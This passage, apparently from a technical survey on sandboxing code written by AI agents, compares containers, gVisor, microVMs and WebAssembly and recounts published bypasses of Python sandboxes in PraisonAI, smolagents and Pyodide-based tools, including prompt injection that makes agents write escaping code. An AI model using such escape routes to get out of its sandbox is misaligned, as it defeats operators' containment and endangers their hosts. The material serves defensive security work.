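NVIDIA recommends several further measures without requiring them, including blocking reads outside the workspace, keeping passwords and keys out of the agent's environment, clearing out sandboxes before code and secrets build up, and giving the sandbox a separate kernel. That the separate kernel is optional suggests NVIDIA expects ordinary operating system controls to stop most serious attacks by prompt injection.

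### Installing packages before the network goes

A program without network access cannot download the packages it imports. MuninAI avoids this problem by running all Python code in one scientific image with fixed contents and no package installation. The sandbox has no network, a read-only filesystem with a single scratch directory, and limits on memory, processes and running time. If a program fails, the system allows at most three repair attempts and stops sooner if the same type of error recurs at the same place. Stopping early suits a container without a network, where retrying a download would fail in the same way.

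CodeAlchemy installs packages as each program needs them, because its dataset draws on 5,430 libraries, too many to install comfortably in one image. During setup, a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) allows connections only to trusted package registries such as PyPI and npm. The packages go into temporary storage in memory and remain available when the program starts in a new, empty network namespace. The system has to end all setup processes before the program starts, because any still running would remain in the old namespace and keep their connection.

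CodeAlchemy builds its sandbox with bubblewrap, a tool that creates namespaces without root privileges. The sandboxed program can read the host's filesystem, except for directories that the sandbox covers with empty temporary storage or blocks by name, such as `/root`. This avoids building an image, but the program can still read a secret in any directory that nobody hid and print it to the output that the system collects. An image that contains only what the program needs doesn't have this weakness.

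Liu and colleagues set their firewall rules inside the container with iptables, Linux's traditional firewall tool. Changing these rules requires a capability that `--cap-drop ALL` removes, so something in the container must have that capability when the rules are set, and the isolation depends on the experiment not having it too. The rules also have to be complete. For example, the basic `iptables` command covers only the older version of internet addresses, so the newer version, IPv6, needs separate rules. An empty namespace has no such gaps because there is nothing to filter.

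Firewall rules can still be sound if the program can't change them. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) apply their rules to the agent's user account and route its traffic through a root-owned proxy that the agent can neither reconfigure nor bypass. This setup suits agents that need some network access throughout their work. For a program that only computes, it's simpler to install the packages while building the image and then start the container with `--network none`.

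### What the restrictions cost an agent

Davidovich and colleagues also measured how well agents work under restrictions. They tested 12 combinations of a model and its agent software on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with three attempts at each task. In the unrestricted condition, agents had root access and an open network. The second condition removed only root access. The strictest condition also made the filesystem read-only outside a few working folders, removed all capabilities and limited the network to 205 domains that developers commonly use.

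Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered them through errors. A blocked website returned a bare refusal (HTTP code 403), and a forbidden write returned the usual read-only error. Before each attempt, the test system checked that every restriction worked and discarded the sandbox if one did not. This check is worth copying because a container missing a restriction still runs harmless programs normally, so running them won't reveal the problem.

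All 12 agents solved fewer tasks under the strictest policy and cost more to run. xAI's Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in the share of tasks solved, 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 dropped 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. With only three attempts per task, these figures are a better guide to the range of effects than to how the models rank.

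Part of the loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something that the policy forbids. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing root access alone lowered it to 66.9%, which accounts for about three quarters of the drop. Many Terminal-Bench tasks involve setting up software, which is easier as root. Losing root would probably affect a program that runs in a prepared image and prints a result far less.

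| Outcome on the 82 solvable tasks | Unrestricted | No root | Strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Agents rarely gave up when they met a restriction. Those that hit the network block did so an average of 10.5 times per attempt, compared with 1.4 times for missing privileges. Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy, and 100 times without restrictions. The restrictions roughly tripled its median cost on both tasks, almost entirely because it built workarounds, such as compiling a set of tools from source when it couldn't download them. It still succeeded 84% of the time on one task, but its success rate on the other fell from 90% to 29%.

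The losses were concentrated in tasks whose standard solution breaks under the policy. The success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on those 32 tasks, but only from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 whose standard solution still works. A team can therefore estimate the losses from a policy by running known solutions under it before paying to run any agent.

The repeated network attempts support one argument for screening, which is that an agent learns little from a bare network error. Screening may not be the only remedy, because a developer could also describe the restrictions in the prompt, but the experiment did not test that alternative. It also did not test security. Even its strictest policy left 205 domains open, so a container with no network would probably hinder agents more on tasks that need downloads.

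### Confinement without a container

The kernel can also enforce limits on a process outside a container. *Sandlock* does this mainly with Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process give up its own access to files and network ports without needing root. The sandbox starts a child process and applies the limits before the child loads the untrusted program. Landlock enforces the rules known in advance, such as which folders the program may read, and a seccomp filter blocks system calls that Landlock doesn't cover. If the kernel is too old to provide all the Landlock rules, Sandlock fails closed.

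Whether to allow a call can depend on values that exist only when the program makes it, such as the address it is trying to connect to. In these cases, the kernel pauses the call and passes it to a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If it checked the address and then let the original call go ahead, another thread could change the address in between. Import screens have the same gap between check and use.

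A developer can also have the supervisor tighten the limits during a run, for instance by cutting network access when an agent finishes installing packages and starts its tests. *Sandlock* recommends using command names only to detect when a new phase begins. Hostile code could rename a forbidden tool or write its own version, so blocking commands by name is no more secure than blocking modules by name.

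On a machine with a laptop processor, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the command from start to finish. At 30 commands a minute, Docker would add roughly eight seconds of waiting each minute, and Sandlock a fraction of a second. Keeping one container open for a whole task would remove most of Docker's delay, but files and processes left by one command would still be there for the next.

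In a test with Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, Sandlock matched the speed of an unconfined program, while Docker reached about 76% of it. In a test of small network messages, Docker added no measurable delay, while Sandlock's supervisor raised the median round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. That increase is negligible compared with the time an agent spends waiting for a language model. Sandlock's developers ran these tests themselves and call them preliminary. They also checked ten permitted and forbidden actions, and Sandlock handled all of them as the policy required, but these checks don't show whether it would withstand a deliberate attack.

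Without cgroups, Sandlock's supervisor tracks memory by adding up what a program requests through certain system calls, and it slows a program by repeatedly pausing and resuming it. *Sandlock* considers this sufficient for faulty code but acknowledges that cgroups are stronger against a program that tries to exhaust the kernel's memory. It also leaves kernel vulnerabilities out of its threat model and recommends a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, for hostile code from several customers on one host.

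## The case for a separate kernel or a runtime with no system calls

The network namespace, the read-only mount and the user ID in the Docker command above are only records in the host kernel's memory, so a program that takes over that kernel can lift all these restrictions at once. People who distrust ordinary containers therefore want another program between hostile code and the host kernel, either a second kernel that serves only the sandbox or a runtime that offers no system calls.

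In April 2026, researchers disclosed a kernel flaw called Copy Fail. According to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), it affected most kinds of Linux and dated from 2017. The kernel keeps recently read files in memory, and every process on the host that reads the same file shares that copy. Copy Fail let an ordinary user change the in-memory copy of a file they had permission only to read, so a read-only filesystem did not prevent the change.

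Some containers resisted the exploit. Docker reported that hosts running Docker Engine 29.4.3 or later were safe even with an unpatched kernel. In a lab test, *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), the kernel did not grant the exploit root privileges in a container started without root. But Docker's fix required an upgrade, and the exploit was public before many Linux distributions had a patch.

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) counted about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel over the two years to May 2026. The five sandbox engines they studied had 11 in total. The ratio exaggerates the difference, since many kernel flaws are in drivers and features that no container can reach. Still, a team that relies on containers has to keep up with a very large number of kernel vulnerabilities.

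### How one system call travels

When an agent-written program in an ordinary container opens `/work/data.csv`, the call goes straight to the host's kernel, which applies the seccomp filter and the file's permissions and then opens the file. To escape the container, an attacker needs one usable flaw in any call the filter allows, and Docker's default filter allows 361 unconditionally. A flaw in runc, the program that sets up containers for Docker, may also be enough.

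Google's gVisor puts a user-space kernel called the Sentry between the program and the host kernel. The Sentry is an ordinary process that does much of what Linux does, and it keeps its own records of processes, open files and network connections. When the program opens a file, gVisor intercepts the call, and the Sentry looks up the path and checks the permissions before it requests the file from the host, using a short list of system calls. Many requests, such as one for the program's process ID, never reach the host.

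An attacker trying to escape from gVisor would normally have to take control of the Sentry and then find a second flaw in the host's kernel. That flaw would have to be in one of the system calls the Sentry is allowed to make; Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84 of them. The Sentry's developers wrote it in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel flaws.

A microVM has a complete Linux kernel of its own, called the guest kernel, and the route is longer. In Firecracker, which Amazon developed, it goes like this:

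1. The program's call goes to the guest kernel, which checks the permissions and finds the file on a virtual disk.
2. If the data isn't already in the guest's memory, the guest kernel places a request in a queue and signals the virtual disk.
3. The signal makes the processor leave the guest and return to KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. KVM notifies the Firecracker process.
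4. Firecracker reads the data from a disk image on the host, using its own system call, and copies it into the guest's memory.

The request that reaches Firecracker contains only a position on the disk and a length. It has no file name or user ID, so an attacker has much less to manipulate.

An attacker in a microVM would usually start by taking over the guest kernel, which may be easy if that kernel is old. The attacker would then need a flaw in Firecracker's virtual devices and a way out of the restricted process that Firecracker runs in. A flaw in KVM could replace both steps, because KVM is part of the host's kernel. A microVM therefore still depends on the host's kernel, but on a much smaller part of it.

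Srnka argues in *E2B Sandboxes Aren't Affected by Copy Fail* that separate kernels protect his company's Firecracker sandboxes. He has a commercial interest in the claim, but it follows from the design. Copy Fail changes files in the memory of the kernel that a program calls, and a program in a microVM calls the guest kernel, not the host's.

### A comparison of five products

Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed five sandbox products on one physical server and tested them with their default settings. They assumed a single operator who runs untrusted code on their own machines. Arrakis, E2B and microsandbox each use a different microVM engine (the software that isolates the code). gVisor is its own engine, and Daytona uses ordinary containers run by runc.

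The researchers recorded which system calls each engine made on the host while the sandbox loaded two Python data libraries 100 times. They also checked 14 kernel features that past exploits had used, ran 28 probes for information about the host, and read two years of security advisories.

| Product and engine | Different host system calls | Risky features in reach (of 14) | Leaks (of 28) | Published flaws in the engine | Engine version in May 2026 |
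|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis (Cloud Hypervisor) | 8 | 12 | 1 | 2, one of them an escape | Unchanged for 471 days |
| E2B, self-hosted (Firecracker) | 13 | 7 | 0 | 2, both escapes | Unchanged for 399 days |
| Microsandbox (libkrun) | 25 | 11 | 0 | 0 | Updated every 1 to 3 months |
| gVisor | 41 | 5 | 2 | 3, no escapes | Current |
| Daytona (runc) | 62 | 11 | 10 | 4, all escapes | Current |

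The system calls are the best evidence for microVMs. Firecracker made the same 13 kinds of call whether the sandbox printed a line of text or loaded the data libraries, which suggests that the guest's work has little influence on what reaches the host. What each sandbox leaked about the host also depended on its design. Daytona revealed the serial numbers of the host's disks, which identify a machine for as long as it keeps those disks, while gVisor revealed the host's total memory and product name.

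The results for risky features are harder to interpret. Arrakis did worst because its guests can open the host's interface for creating more virtual machines, a setting its developers could change. The column's results also aren't directly comparable, because a feature within reach in Daytona belongs to the host's kernel, while a request for one in a microVM may go to the guest kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov acknowledge that an exploit's success depends on the guest kernel's version.

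A small attack surface also doesn't rule out escapes. Firecracker's filter allows only 55 system calls, the fewest in the study, yet its first two escape-type flaws in this period appeared in 2026. One was in a virtual device and the other in the helper program that confines Firecracker. Nobody had published a complete host takeover using either. Libkrun's count of zero escape-type flaws is weak evidence of safety, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of it and no public fuzzing (automated testing with malformed input). Of the five engines, only gVisor had continuous public fuzzing.

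How quickly fixes arrived depended far more on the product than on its engine. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always published a fix on the day they announced the flaw, and gVisor's recent fixes came out 165 to 458 days before the announcement. But Arrakis had skipped 12 releases of its engine, and the default version in self-hosted E2B had lacked the fix for one of Firecracker's escape-type flaws for at least 44 days. Daytona had the weakest boundary but received runc's fixes through Docker. An operator who chooses a microVM for its isolation should therefore also check who updates it.

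Daytona is a poor stand-in for a locked-down container because it starts containers in Docker's privileged mode, which turns off the default seccomp filter and several other protections. The strict Docker command would block some of the features available in Daytona, but it would probably leave many of the leaks, because they come from sharing a kernel. The four flaws in runc matter to anyone who uses it.

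Andronchik and Lokhmakov declined to rank the products overall. gVisor was the only one whose resistance to escapes they accepted without reservations. They did not cover attacks by one customer on another or leaks through shared hardware, both of which matter to a service open to the public. A second part, on how the products configure their sandboxes, does not seem to have appeared yet.

### Start-up time and overhead

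Published start-up times are hard to compare because teams time different things. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) measured about 6.5 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine. Its own design leaves out the general-purpose machine emulator, the firmware and the guest's operating system, and starts in about a tenth of a second, 65.2 times faster. So most of the 6.5 seconds was spent on software that a single program may not need.

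MicroVMs keep the guest kernel but drop most of the emulated hardware. Pillar Security, a security vendor, says E2B starts a Firecracker machine in about 150 milliseconds. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 200 to 500 milliseconds given earlier for starting a container, because the two come from different systems. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandboxes DeepSeek uses to train its agents, reports that microVMs start more slowly than containers and use more memory. DeepSeek still uses both heavily, but mainly uses containers for software engineering tasks.

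The isolation boundary may account for only part of a sandbox's start-up time. *Readie* (2026) attributes long start-up times to fetching the packages and data that a script needs. Its system starts sandboxes from memory snapshots that already contain common packages, which cut both start-up time and total time across 15,000 scripts. A team that finds microVMs slow should check how it delivers packages before giving up the separate kernel.

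Agents also spend most of their time waiting for a model. *Airlock* (2026) added a layer of isolation to an agent that already ran in a virtual machine. Local work took 33% longer, rising from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, but the user's total wait rose by only 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Model calls took up more than 70% of the total both with and without the added layer. These are the developers' own measurements, and the overhead was higher for tasks with heavy network traffic.

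Startup time matters more for short snippets. *Sandlock* argues that containers and microVMs are too heavy for a Python call that takes 50 milliseconds. Starting a new microVM for each call would take 150 milliseconds, three times as long as running the code. Reusing one microVM for a whole task avoids this delay but has the same drawback as reusing a container.

Some programs also don't work under a separate kernel. Sandlock warns that gVisor can break build tools that depend on fine details of system calls. Programs that use io_uring, a fast Linux interface for reading and writing data, get an error under gVisor because the Sentry doesn't provide it. On Apple computers, *SideKernel* (2026) tested five microVM sandboxes on 23 things that a coding agent's user might want to do. SideKernel's own sandbox and Docker Sandboxes passed 19 tests, and the other three passed 12. SideKernel's developers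 chose the tests, and two of the other products serve a different purpose, so the scores are only a rough guide. A program that reads a table and prints a result would run into far fewer of these problems.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format for compiled code that has no instruction for making a system call. A runtime in a browser or on a server executes the code. A WebAssembly program, called a module, can read and write only its own block of memory, and it can call only the outside functions that the host supplied when loading it.

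Suppose the host supplies a single function, `get_row`, which returns one row of a table. The module can fetch rows and compute with them. It can't open a file or a network connection, because it has no function for either. An attacker would have to find a flaw in the runtime or in `get_row`. A developer can review a list of one function much more easily than a list of 361 system calls.

Ordinary Python needs far more than one function. Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly with Emscripten, which adds a JavaScript layer to replace the missing operating system. This layer includes an in-memory filesystem and functions that let the compiled code run JavaScript in the host.

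Tokarev and Pearl (2026), in *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, tested seven products that ran Python through Pyodide and escaped from all seven. Each product used a blocklist to forbid certain imports or Python functions, but none of the blocklists accounted for a standard module that calls compiled functions directly, or for the functions that Emscripten makes available to it. The developers had assumed that blocking Python's usual names for an operation would remove the operation. The program could escape through the host's interface without breaking WebAssembly's memory protection, which still worked.

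Terrarium, which the AI company Cohere published for running model-written Python, had two such flaws. Cohere had given Python a restricted set of JavaScript objects, but code could follow their chain of inheritance back to what Cohere had left out. Version 1.0.1 fixed that flaw, CVE-2026-5752, but not the route through compiled functions, now listed as CVE-2026-61522 with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Cohere archived the project without fixing the second flaw. Terrarium's developers intended it to run in a container, so escaped code gets the permissions of the container's process, and the container's restrictions determine what that code can do next.

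In the other products, too, the damage depended on what surrounded Pyodide. Four of the seven ran it in Node.js, a JavaScript runtime that normally gives code the full rights of its process. One of these was the workflow tool n8n, whose process held users' passwords and access keys for other services. Deno, another JavaScript runtime, requires explicit permission to read files, use the network or start programs. Hugging Face's agent framework smolagents ran Pyodide in Deno but had granted permission to start programs, so escaped code could start them too. In LangChain's sandbox, one route bypassed Deno's permission check for starting programs.

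Most of the fixes moved or removed the boundary. n8n now runs Python in a separate process, Grist's developers moved their spreadsheet's Python to Deno with fewer permissions, and Hugging Face removed its WebAssembly option. Tokarev and Pearl recommend allowlisting imports, removing the module that calls compiled code, and stripping out unneeded Emscripten functions. They also recommend operating system controls outside all of these.

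Tokarev and Pearl chose their targets, so seven out of seven is not an estimate of how often WebAssembly sandboxes fail. Their findings are evidence against putting a complete Python interpreter in WebAssembly and then trying to restrict Python. The findings provide little evidence about a module with one or two carefully written host functions, although few existing Python programs could run in such a module unchanged.

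### What a virtual machine shares with its host

A separate kernel can't protect files that the host shares with the guest. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials on a Mac* reported in July 2026 that researchers at Accomplish AI had used a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel to become root inside the virtual machine of Anthropic's agent Cowork, and had then read files across the Mac. Techzine explains that the guest could write to the Mac's filesystem.

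Cowork's virtual machine was also vulnerable before it started. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, several versions of the desktop app checked that the machine's disk image existed and had the right version marker, but did not verify its contents. Malicious code already running under the user's account could alter the image, and later sessions would use it. A cryptographic check of the whole image just before each start would detect such a change. Anthropic now runs Cowork sessions on its own servers by default.

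## Can a screen stop code written to pass it?

People who trust screening and people who trust only the operating system first disagree over code written to get past the screen. A screen has a fair chance of catching an honest mistake, but an attacker who knows what it looks for will leave that out. For full Python, the security advisories of 2025 and 2026 are strong evidence against trusting screens. Screening a very small language is more promising but has been tested much less.

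### What has to be true for an import screen to work

A screen that reads import statements can keep a program away from forbidden modules only if all of the following are true:

1. A program has to name a module in an import statement before it can use it.
2. The source code contains every name that the program will use.
3. Permitted modules do not lead to forbidden ones.
4. No further code arrives after the check.

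Most ordinary programs behave as if these were rules of the language, but Python guarantees none of them.

An import statement loads a module if it isn't already in memory and gives the program a name for it. The interpreter loads dozens of modules for its own use before a program starts, so a program that can reach one of them another way doesn't need to import it. Reflection makes this possible because Python links its objects to one another. An object leads to its class, a function to the variables of the module that defines it, and an error to a record of the functions that were running when it occurred. Debuggers and test tools depend on these links, so Python's developers can't simply remove them. An import hook like Lehmann's doesn't stop this kind of access, because the program imports nothing.

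A program can also construct names while it runs. For example, it can join "sq" and "rt" and look up the function with that name in `math`. The syntax tree contains the two parts separately, and neither matches a list entry for `sqrt`. Legitimate programs do this too, for example when a settings file determines which statistical function to apply. A screen can reject the built-in functions that look things up by name, as *SeqMaestro* does with `getattr`, but Python performs similar lookups in less obvious places.

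Permitted modules import other modules, which a program can often access as attributes. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, a tutorial for the agent framework smolagents, gives the example of `random`, which holds a reference to `os`. A developer who permits `random` so a program can shuffle a list also gives it access to `os`, unless another check blocks that attribute. Many scientific libraries also contain compiled code, which does not appear in the program's syntax tree and can make any system call the process is allowed to make.

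Finally, some data formats can carry code. Python's pickle format saves objects to a file, and restoring them can run code that the file's author chose. In the code being screened, this appears only as an instruction to load a file. The same problem can arise when results come back from a sandbox. Hugging Face's *Python code executors* explains that smolagents exchanges data with its remote sandboxes as JSON, a plain format for values, and advises developers to turn on pickle only if they fully trust the execution environment. With pickle on, an object returned by hostile code could run more code in the agent's own process, outside the sandbox.

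### What Rice's theorem rules out

A more ambitious screen could trace how values move through a program instead of matching names. This catches more, but it has a mathematical limit. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to nearly every question about what programs compute.

Each program *p* computes a function φₚ, which is undefined on any input for which *p* never stops. Let *S* be a set of computable functions that contains at least one such function but not all of them. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program *p*, whether φₚ belongs to *S*.

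The theorem is about inputs and outputs, while a screen mainly checks for actions such as opening a network connection, which Turing's result covers directly. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever open a connection. For any program P that only computes, we could build a second program Q that runs P and then opens a connection. Q opens a connection exactly when P stops, so checking Q would determine whether P stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every P.

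Three conditions limit how this applies to agent-written code. First, the question must be about the program's behaviour rather than its text. The short screen shown earlier can detect the statement `import os` without error because it only has to check the text.

The proof also assumes unlimited time and memory. A container with a 30-second limit has neither, so in principle a checker could work out everything a program might do before the deadline. But most programs have too many possible inputs and states to check. The easiest way to find out what a program does in 30 seconds is to run it, and doing that safely requires a sandbox.

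Rice's theorem rules out a screen for full Python that admits every harmless program and rejects every harmful one. It does allow a screen that is safe but too strict. A screen that rejects everything never admits a harmful program, and a more useful one could reject whatever it can't show to be safe, though it would also reject some harmless programs. The theorem doesn't explain the failures below, which came from much simpler gaps.

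### Five advisories for PraisonAI

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for teams of agents. Its `execute_code` tool ran Python with up to three protections: a check of the syntax tree, a search of the source text for dangerous patterns, and a reduced set of built-in functions. In the default mode the program ran in a separate process, but that process could still use the host's network and filesystem, so nothing else contained a program that got past those protections.

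GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, keeps a database of security advisories that lists five for this tool in eleven weeks of 2026. Severity is on the standard scale from 0 to 10. PraisonAI numbers the versions of its two packages separately.

| Advisory | Published | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34938 | April 1 | 10.0, critical | praisonaiagents 1.5.90 |
| CVE-2026-39888 | April 8 | 9.9, critical | praisonaiagents 1.5.115 |
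| CVE-2026-40158 | April 10 | 8.6, high | praisonai 4.5.128 |
| CVE-2026-47392 | May 29 | 9.9, critical | praisonai 4.6.40 |
| GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9 | June 18 | 6.5, medium | praisonaiagents 1.6.59 |

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34938* (2026), code could get past all three protections by bypassing a guard on attribute lookups. The guard blocked names that began with an underscore, but it checked each name by calling one of the name's own methods. This works for ordinary strings, but a Python program can define its own string type with its own version of that method, so the code being restricted could control the result of the check. Guards of this kind can avoid the problem by accepting only Python's built-in string type.

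The flaw described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-39888* (2026) was a difference between two lists of blocked attribute names in PraisonAI. Direct mode, which ran code in the agent's own process, blocked more than 30 names. The default mode, called `sandbox`, had a separate list of only 11, which omitted some attributes that lead from an error to the interpreter's internal state. The longer list included those attributes, so the developers evidently knew they were dangerous.

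*PYSEC-2026-486* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of flaws in open-source software, suggests that both modes use one shared list and that the syntax-tree check refuse every attribute that begins with an underscore. It also suggests adding the search for dangerous text patterns to the default mode, which had lacked it. The underscore rule is good because it covers attributes that nobody has thought to list, but it can't replace the list because several of the dangerous names don't begin with an underscore.

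An advisory for the direct mode, the one with the longer list, followed two days later. That mode's filter examined only names that followed a dot. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-40158 Detail* explains that Python can also look up an attribute whose name the program supplies as text. The parser represents that text as a constant, and the filter didn't check constants. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40158* (2026) lists version 4.5.128 as the fix. By May, PraisonAI's syntax-tree check also searched constants for forbidden names, which works as long as the name appears in one piece.

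The bypass in GitLab's *CVE-2026-47392* (2026) still worked after the patches for all three earlier flaws. The sandbox's developers had let programs use a few built-in functions that seemed harmless, such as those for printing text or measuring its length. These were Python's original functions, and each carried a link to the module it came from, which also contained the functions the developers had withheld.

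Exploiting this flaw also required other gaps. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-463* (2026), the check for forbidden calls covered only functions called by a plain name, and the check of constants missed names that a program assembled as it ran. The immediate fix added one more attribute to the blocklist, but the entry calls such sandboxes "fundamentally insecure" and recommends operating system controls, containers or WebAssembly instead. WebAssembly would need care too, given how the blocklists around Pyodide failed.

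News of this flaw also spread slowly. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47392* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the CVE record's publication to July 21, 53 days after GitLab's advisory. A team that followed only CVE records could have run a vulnerable version during those weeks without knowing it.

In June, GitLab's *GHSA-pv2j-rghr-v5r9* (2026) described a way around the whole blocklist. PraisonAI had replaced Python's attribute lookup function with a guarded version, but Python's text formatting can also look up attributes, in compiled code that never calls the replacement. By assembling names at run time, a program could read every attribute the list was supposed to protect, and adding more names to the list would not have prevented this.

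This flaw received a lower severity score because it only allowed reading. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3533* (2026) reports that the obvious way to turn it into code execution required importing a standard module, which the syntax-tree check blocked, so the import screen limited the damage. The reporter thought other ways might exist and estimated a severity of about 8.8 if somebody found one.

The reporter also suggested three repairs. PraisonAI could forbid the formatting methods, which would break many harmless programs, or supply a text type with stricter formatting. Or it could stop claiming that the sandbox provides security and tell users to run code in a container, gVisor or a microVM. The last option is the most dependable because it doesn't require anyone to find every other operation that looks up attributes in compiled code.

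A person normally has to approve each use of `execute_code`, which gives users some protection. But PraisonAI's fully autonomous mode, its chatbot launchers and the project's own system for sorting bug reports all turn approval off. In these settings, agents that read web pages or messages from strangers are exposed to prompt injection, and nobody checks the code.

Five flaws in one project don't show how often other screens fail, and researchers may have looked harder at PraisonAI after the first report. A series of patches is not in itself a sign of bad design, since the Linux kernel receives far more of them. But a kernel patch usually corrects a mistake in how Linux handles one of a fixed set of system calls. PraisonAI's developers had to anticipate every feature of Python that could lead to a forbidden function, and most of those features exist for other purposes. Stinner had the same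 experience with pysandbox more than a decade earlier.

### smolagents and its own interpreter

Hugging Face took a more thorough approach in smolagents. Its local executor parses the program into a syntax tree and carries out the operations itself, one at a time, rather than checking the program and then handing it to Python. Any operation the developers haven't implemented causes an error, so a language feature they overlooked is unavailable, whereas a blocklist would let it through.

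The executor lets code import only the modules on an allowlist. In early 2025 the default list contained 11 standard modules, including `math`, `datetime`, `re` and `random`, and developers could add others. The executor also stopped any `while` loop after a million iterations.

Because the executor performs each operation, it can check a name after the program has computed it. Hugging Face also added a check on the value each operation returns, to keep dangerous functions and modules away from the program. This deals with much of what defeated PraisonAI's static checks. However, when a program calls a function from a permitted library, the real Python interpreter runs that function, so the executor controls only what goes into it and what comes out.

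GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (July 27, 2025) reports that attackers could use approved modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. The screen failed because approved modules could lead to forbidden ones, a risk Hugging Face's tutorial had warned about. Version 1.17.0 fixed the flaw.

GitLab gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) gives it 9.9, and OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) gives it only 7.6. The lowest score applies if a user must take some action first and the harm stays within the component under attack. Whether those conditions hold depends on how a team has set up its agent, so the scores for PraisonAI are only a rough guide too.

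A second escape followed on September 3, 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) attributes it to incomplete checks on attributes with double underscores and gives it a severity of 7.6. The attacker must first use a prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. This is a real obstacle if the agent works only on its owner's files, but an agent that browses the web may encounter such instructions at any time. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 1.21.0.

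The fix was incomplete. NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail*, published in March 2026, locates the remaining gaps in the parts of the executor that handle function calls, `with` statements and updates such as `x += 1`. Writing a new interpreter has this drawback because each kind of statement needs its own correct checks. An exploit was already public, and according to NVD, the vendor had not responded to an early warning. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* rated the flaw 6.3 and still listed no fix in late May.

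Permitting a library can also cause trouble even if no code escapes. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) describes a flaw that lets code in the executor make the host send web requests chosen by an attacker. Miggo's *CVE-2026-2654*, from a security vendor, explains that once a developer permits the `requests` library, the executor doesn't check which addresses it contacts, which could include internal services that outsiders can't reach. It is debatable whether this is a flaw in the executor, since the library is meant to contact addresses. Either way, an import list can only permit or refuse the whole library.

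Hugging Face now makes weaker security claims for the executor than it once did. In a tutorial from early 2025, it called the executor "more secure" than the ordinary interpreter and a first layer of security, but conceded that no local Python sandbox could be watertight. By June 2026, its reference documentation said of the executor, "It is not a security sandbox", and directed anyone with untrusted code to a remote executor, such as a Docker container or an E2B sandbox. This change is telling because Hugging Face had built the executor from scratch and repaired it several times, so it had every reason to defend the design.

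The change also helps developers, who might otherwise mistake a list of permitted imports for isolation. In the 2025 version, agents ran generated code in the local environment by default, and a safe default would help developers more than a warning in the documentation does.

### A language small enough to check

Defenders of screening can reply that PraisonAI and smolagents both tried to support too much of Python. If a language has only a few operations, its developer can examine each one and reject everything else. The following check accepts formulas for a price:

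```python
import ast

NODES = (ast.Expression, ast.BinOp, ast.Add, ast.Sub, ast.Mult,
         ast.Constant, ast.Name, ast.Load)
NAMES = {"price", "quantity", "discount"}

def accepts(source):
    tree = ast.parse(source, mode="eval")
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if not isinstance(node, NODES):
            return False
        if isinstance(node, ast.Name) and node.id not in NAMES:
            return False
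        if isinstance(node, ast.Constant) and type(node.value) not in (int, float):
            return False
    return True
```

This screen accepts `price * quantity - discount`. It rejects `price.real`, although that is harmless, because the dot produces an attribute node and attribute nodes aren't on the list. Function calls fail because call nodes aren't on the list either. Text passes the list because it is a constant, but the last test rejects it because only numbers are allowed. Loops and import statements fail before the list is checked, because with `mode="eval"` the parser raises an error for anything other than a single expression. If the three names refer to plain numbers, an accepted formula can only add, subtract and multiply.

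Rice's theorem is not an obstacle here because the language isn't general-purpose. Every formula stops, and its length limits how much work it can do. The list leaves out exponentiation because a very short formula that uses it can produce a number too large for the computer's memory. None of PraisonAI's five flaws could occur in this language because it has no attribute lookups, no function calls and no way to define a new kind of object. The parser is still exposed to hostile input, so it needs the limits described earlier.

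DrugClaw's language allows more than these formulas do but less than full Python. Its ban on class definitions removes the usual way to build the deceptive text object in PraisonAI's first advisory, and its 24 built-in names leave out most of the functions that look things up by name. But its programs can use four standard modules, which run as ordinary Python and load other modules. One of the four, `re`, searches text for patterns, and some patterns take an extremely long time even on short texts, which is another reason for DrugClaw's time limit.

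Attributes are the hardest part to restrict. *SeqMaestro* and Lehmann use allowlists for modules but blocklists for attributes, refusing only names that begin with two underscores or appear on a list. An attribute allowlist would have to name every method that a program may use on every type of object, such as `append` on lists and `split` on text. This is manageable for a language with four modules, but for a large data library, someone would have to review a very long list of methods and repeat the work whenever the library changes.

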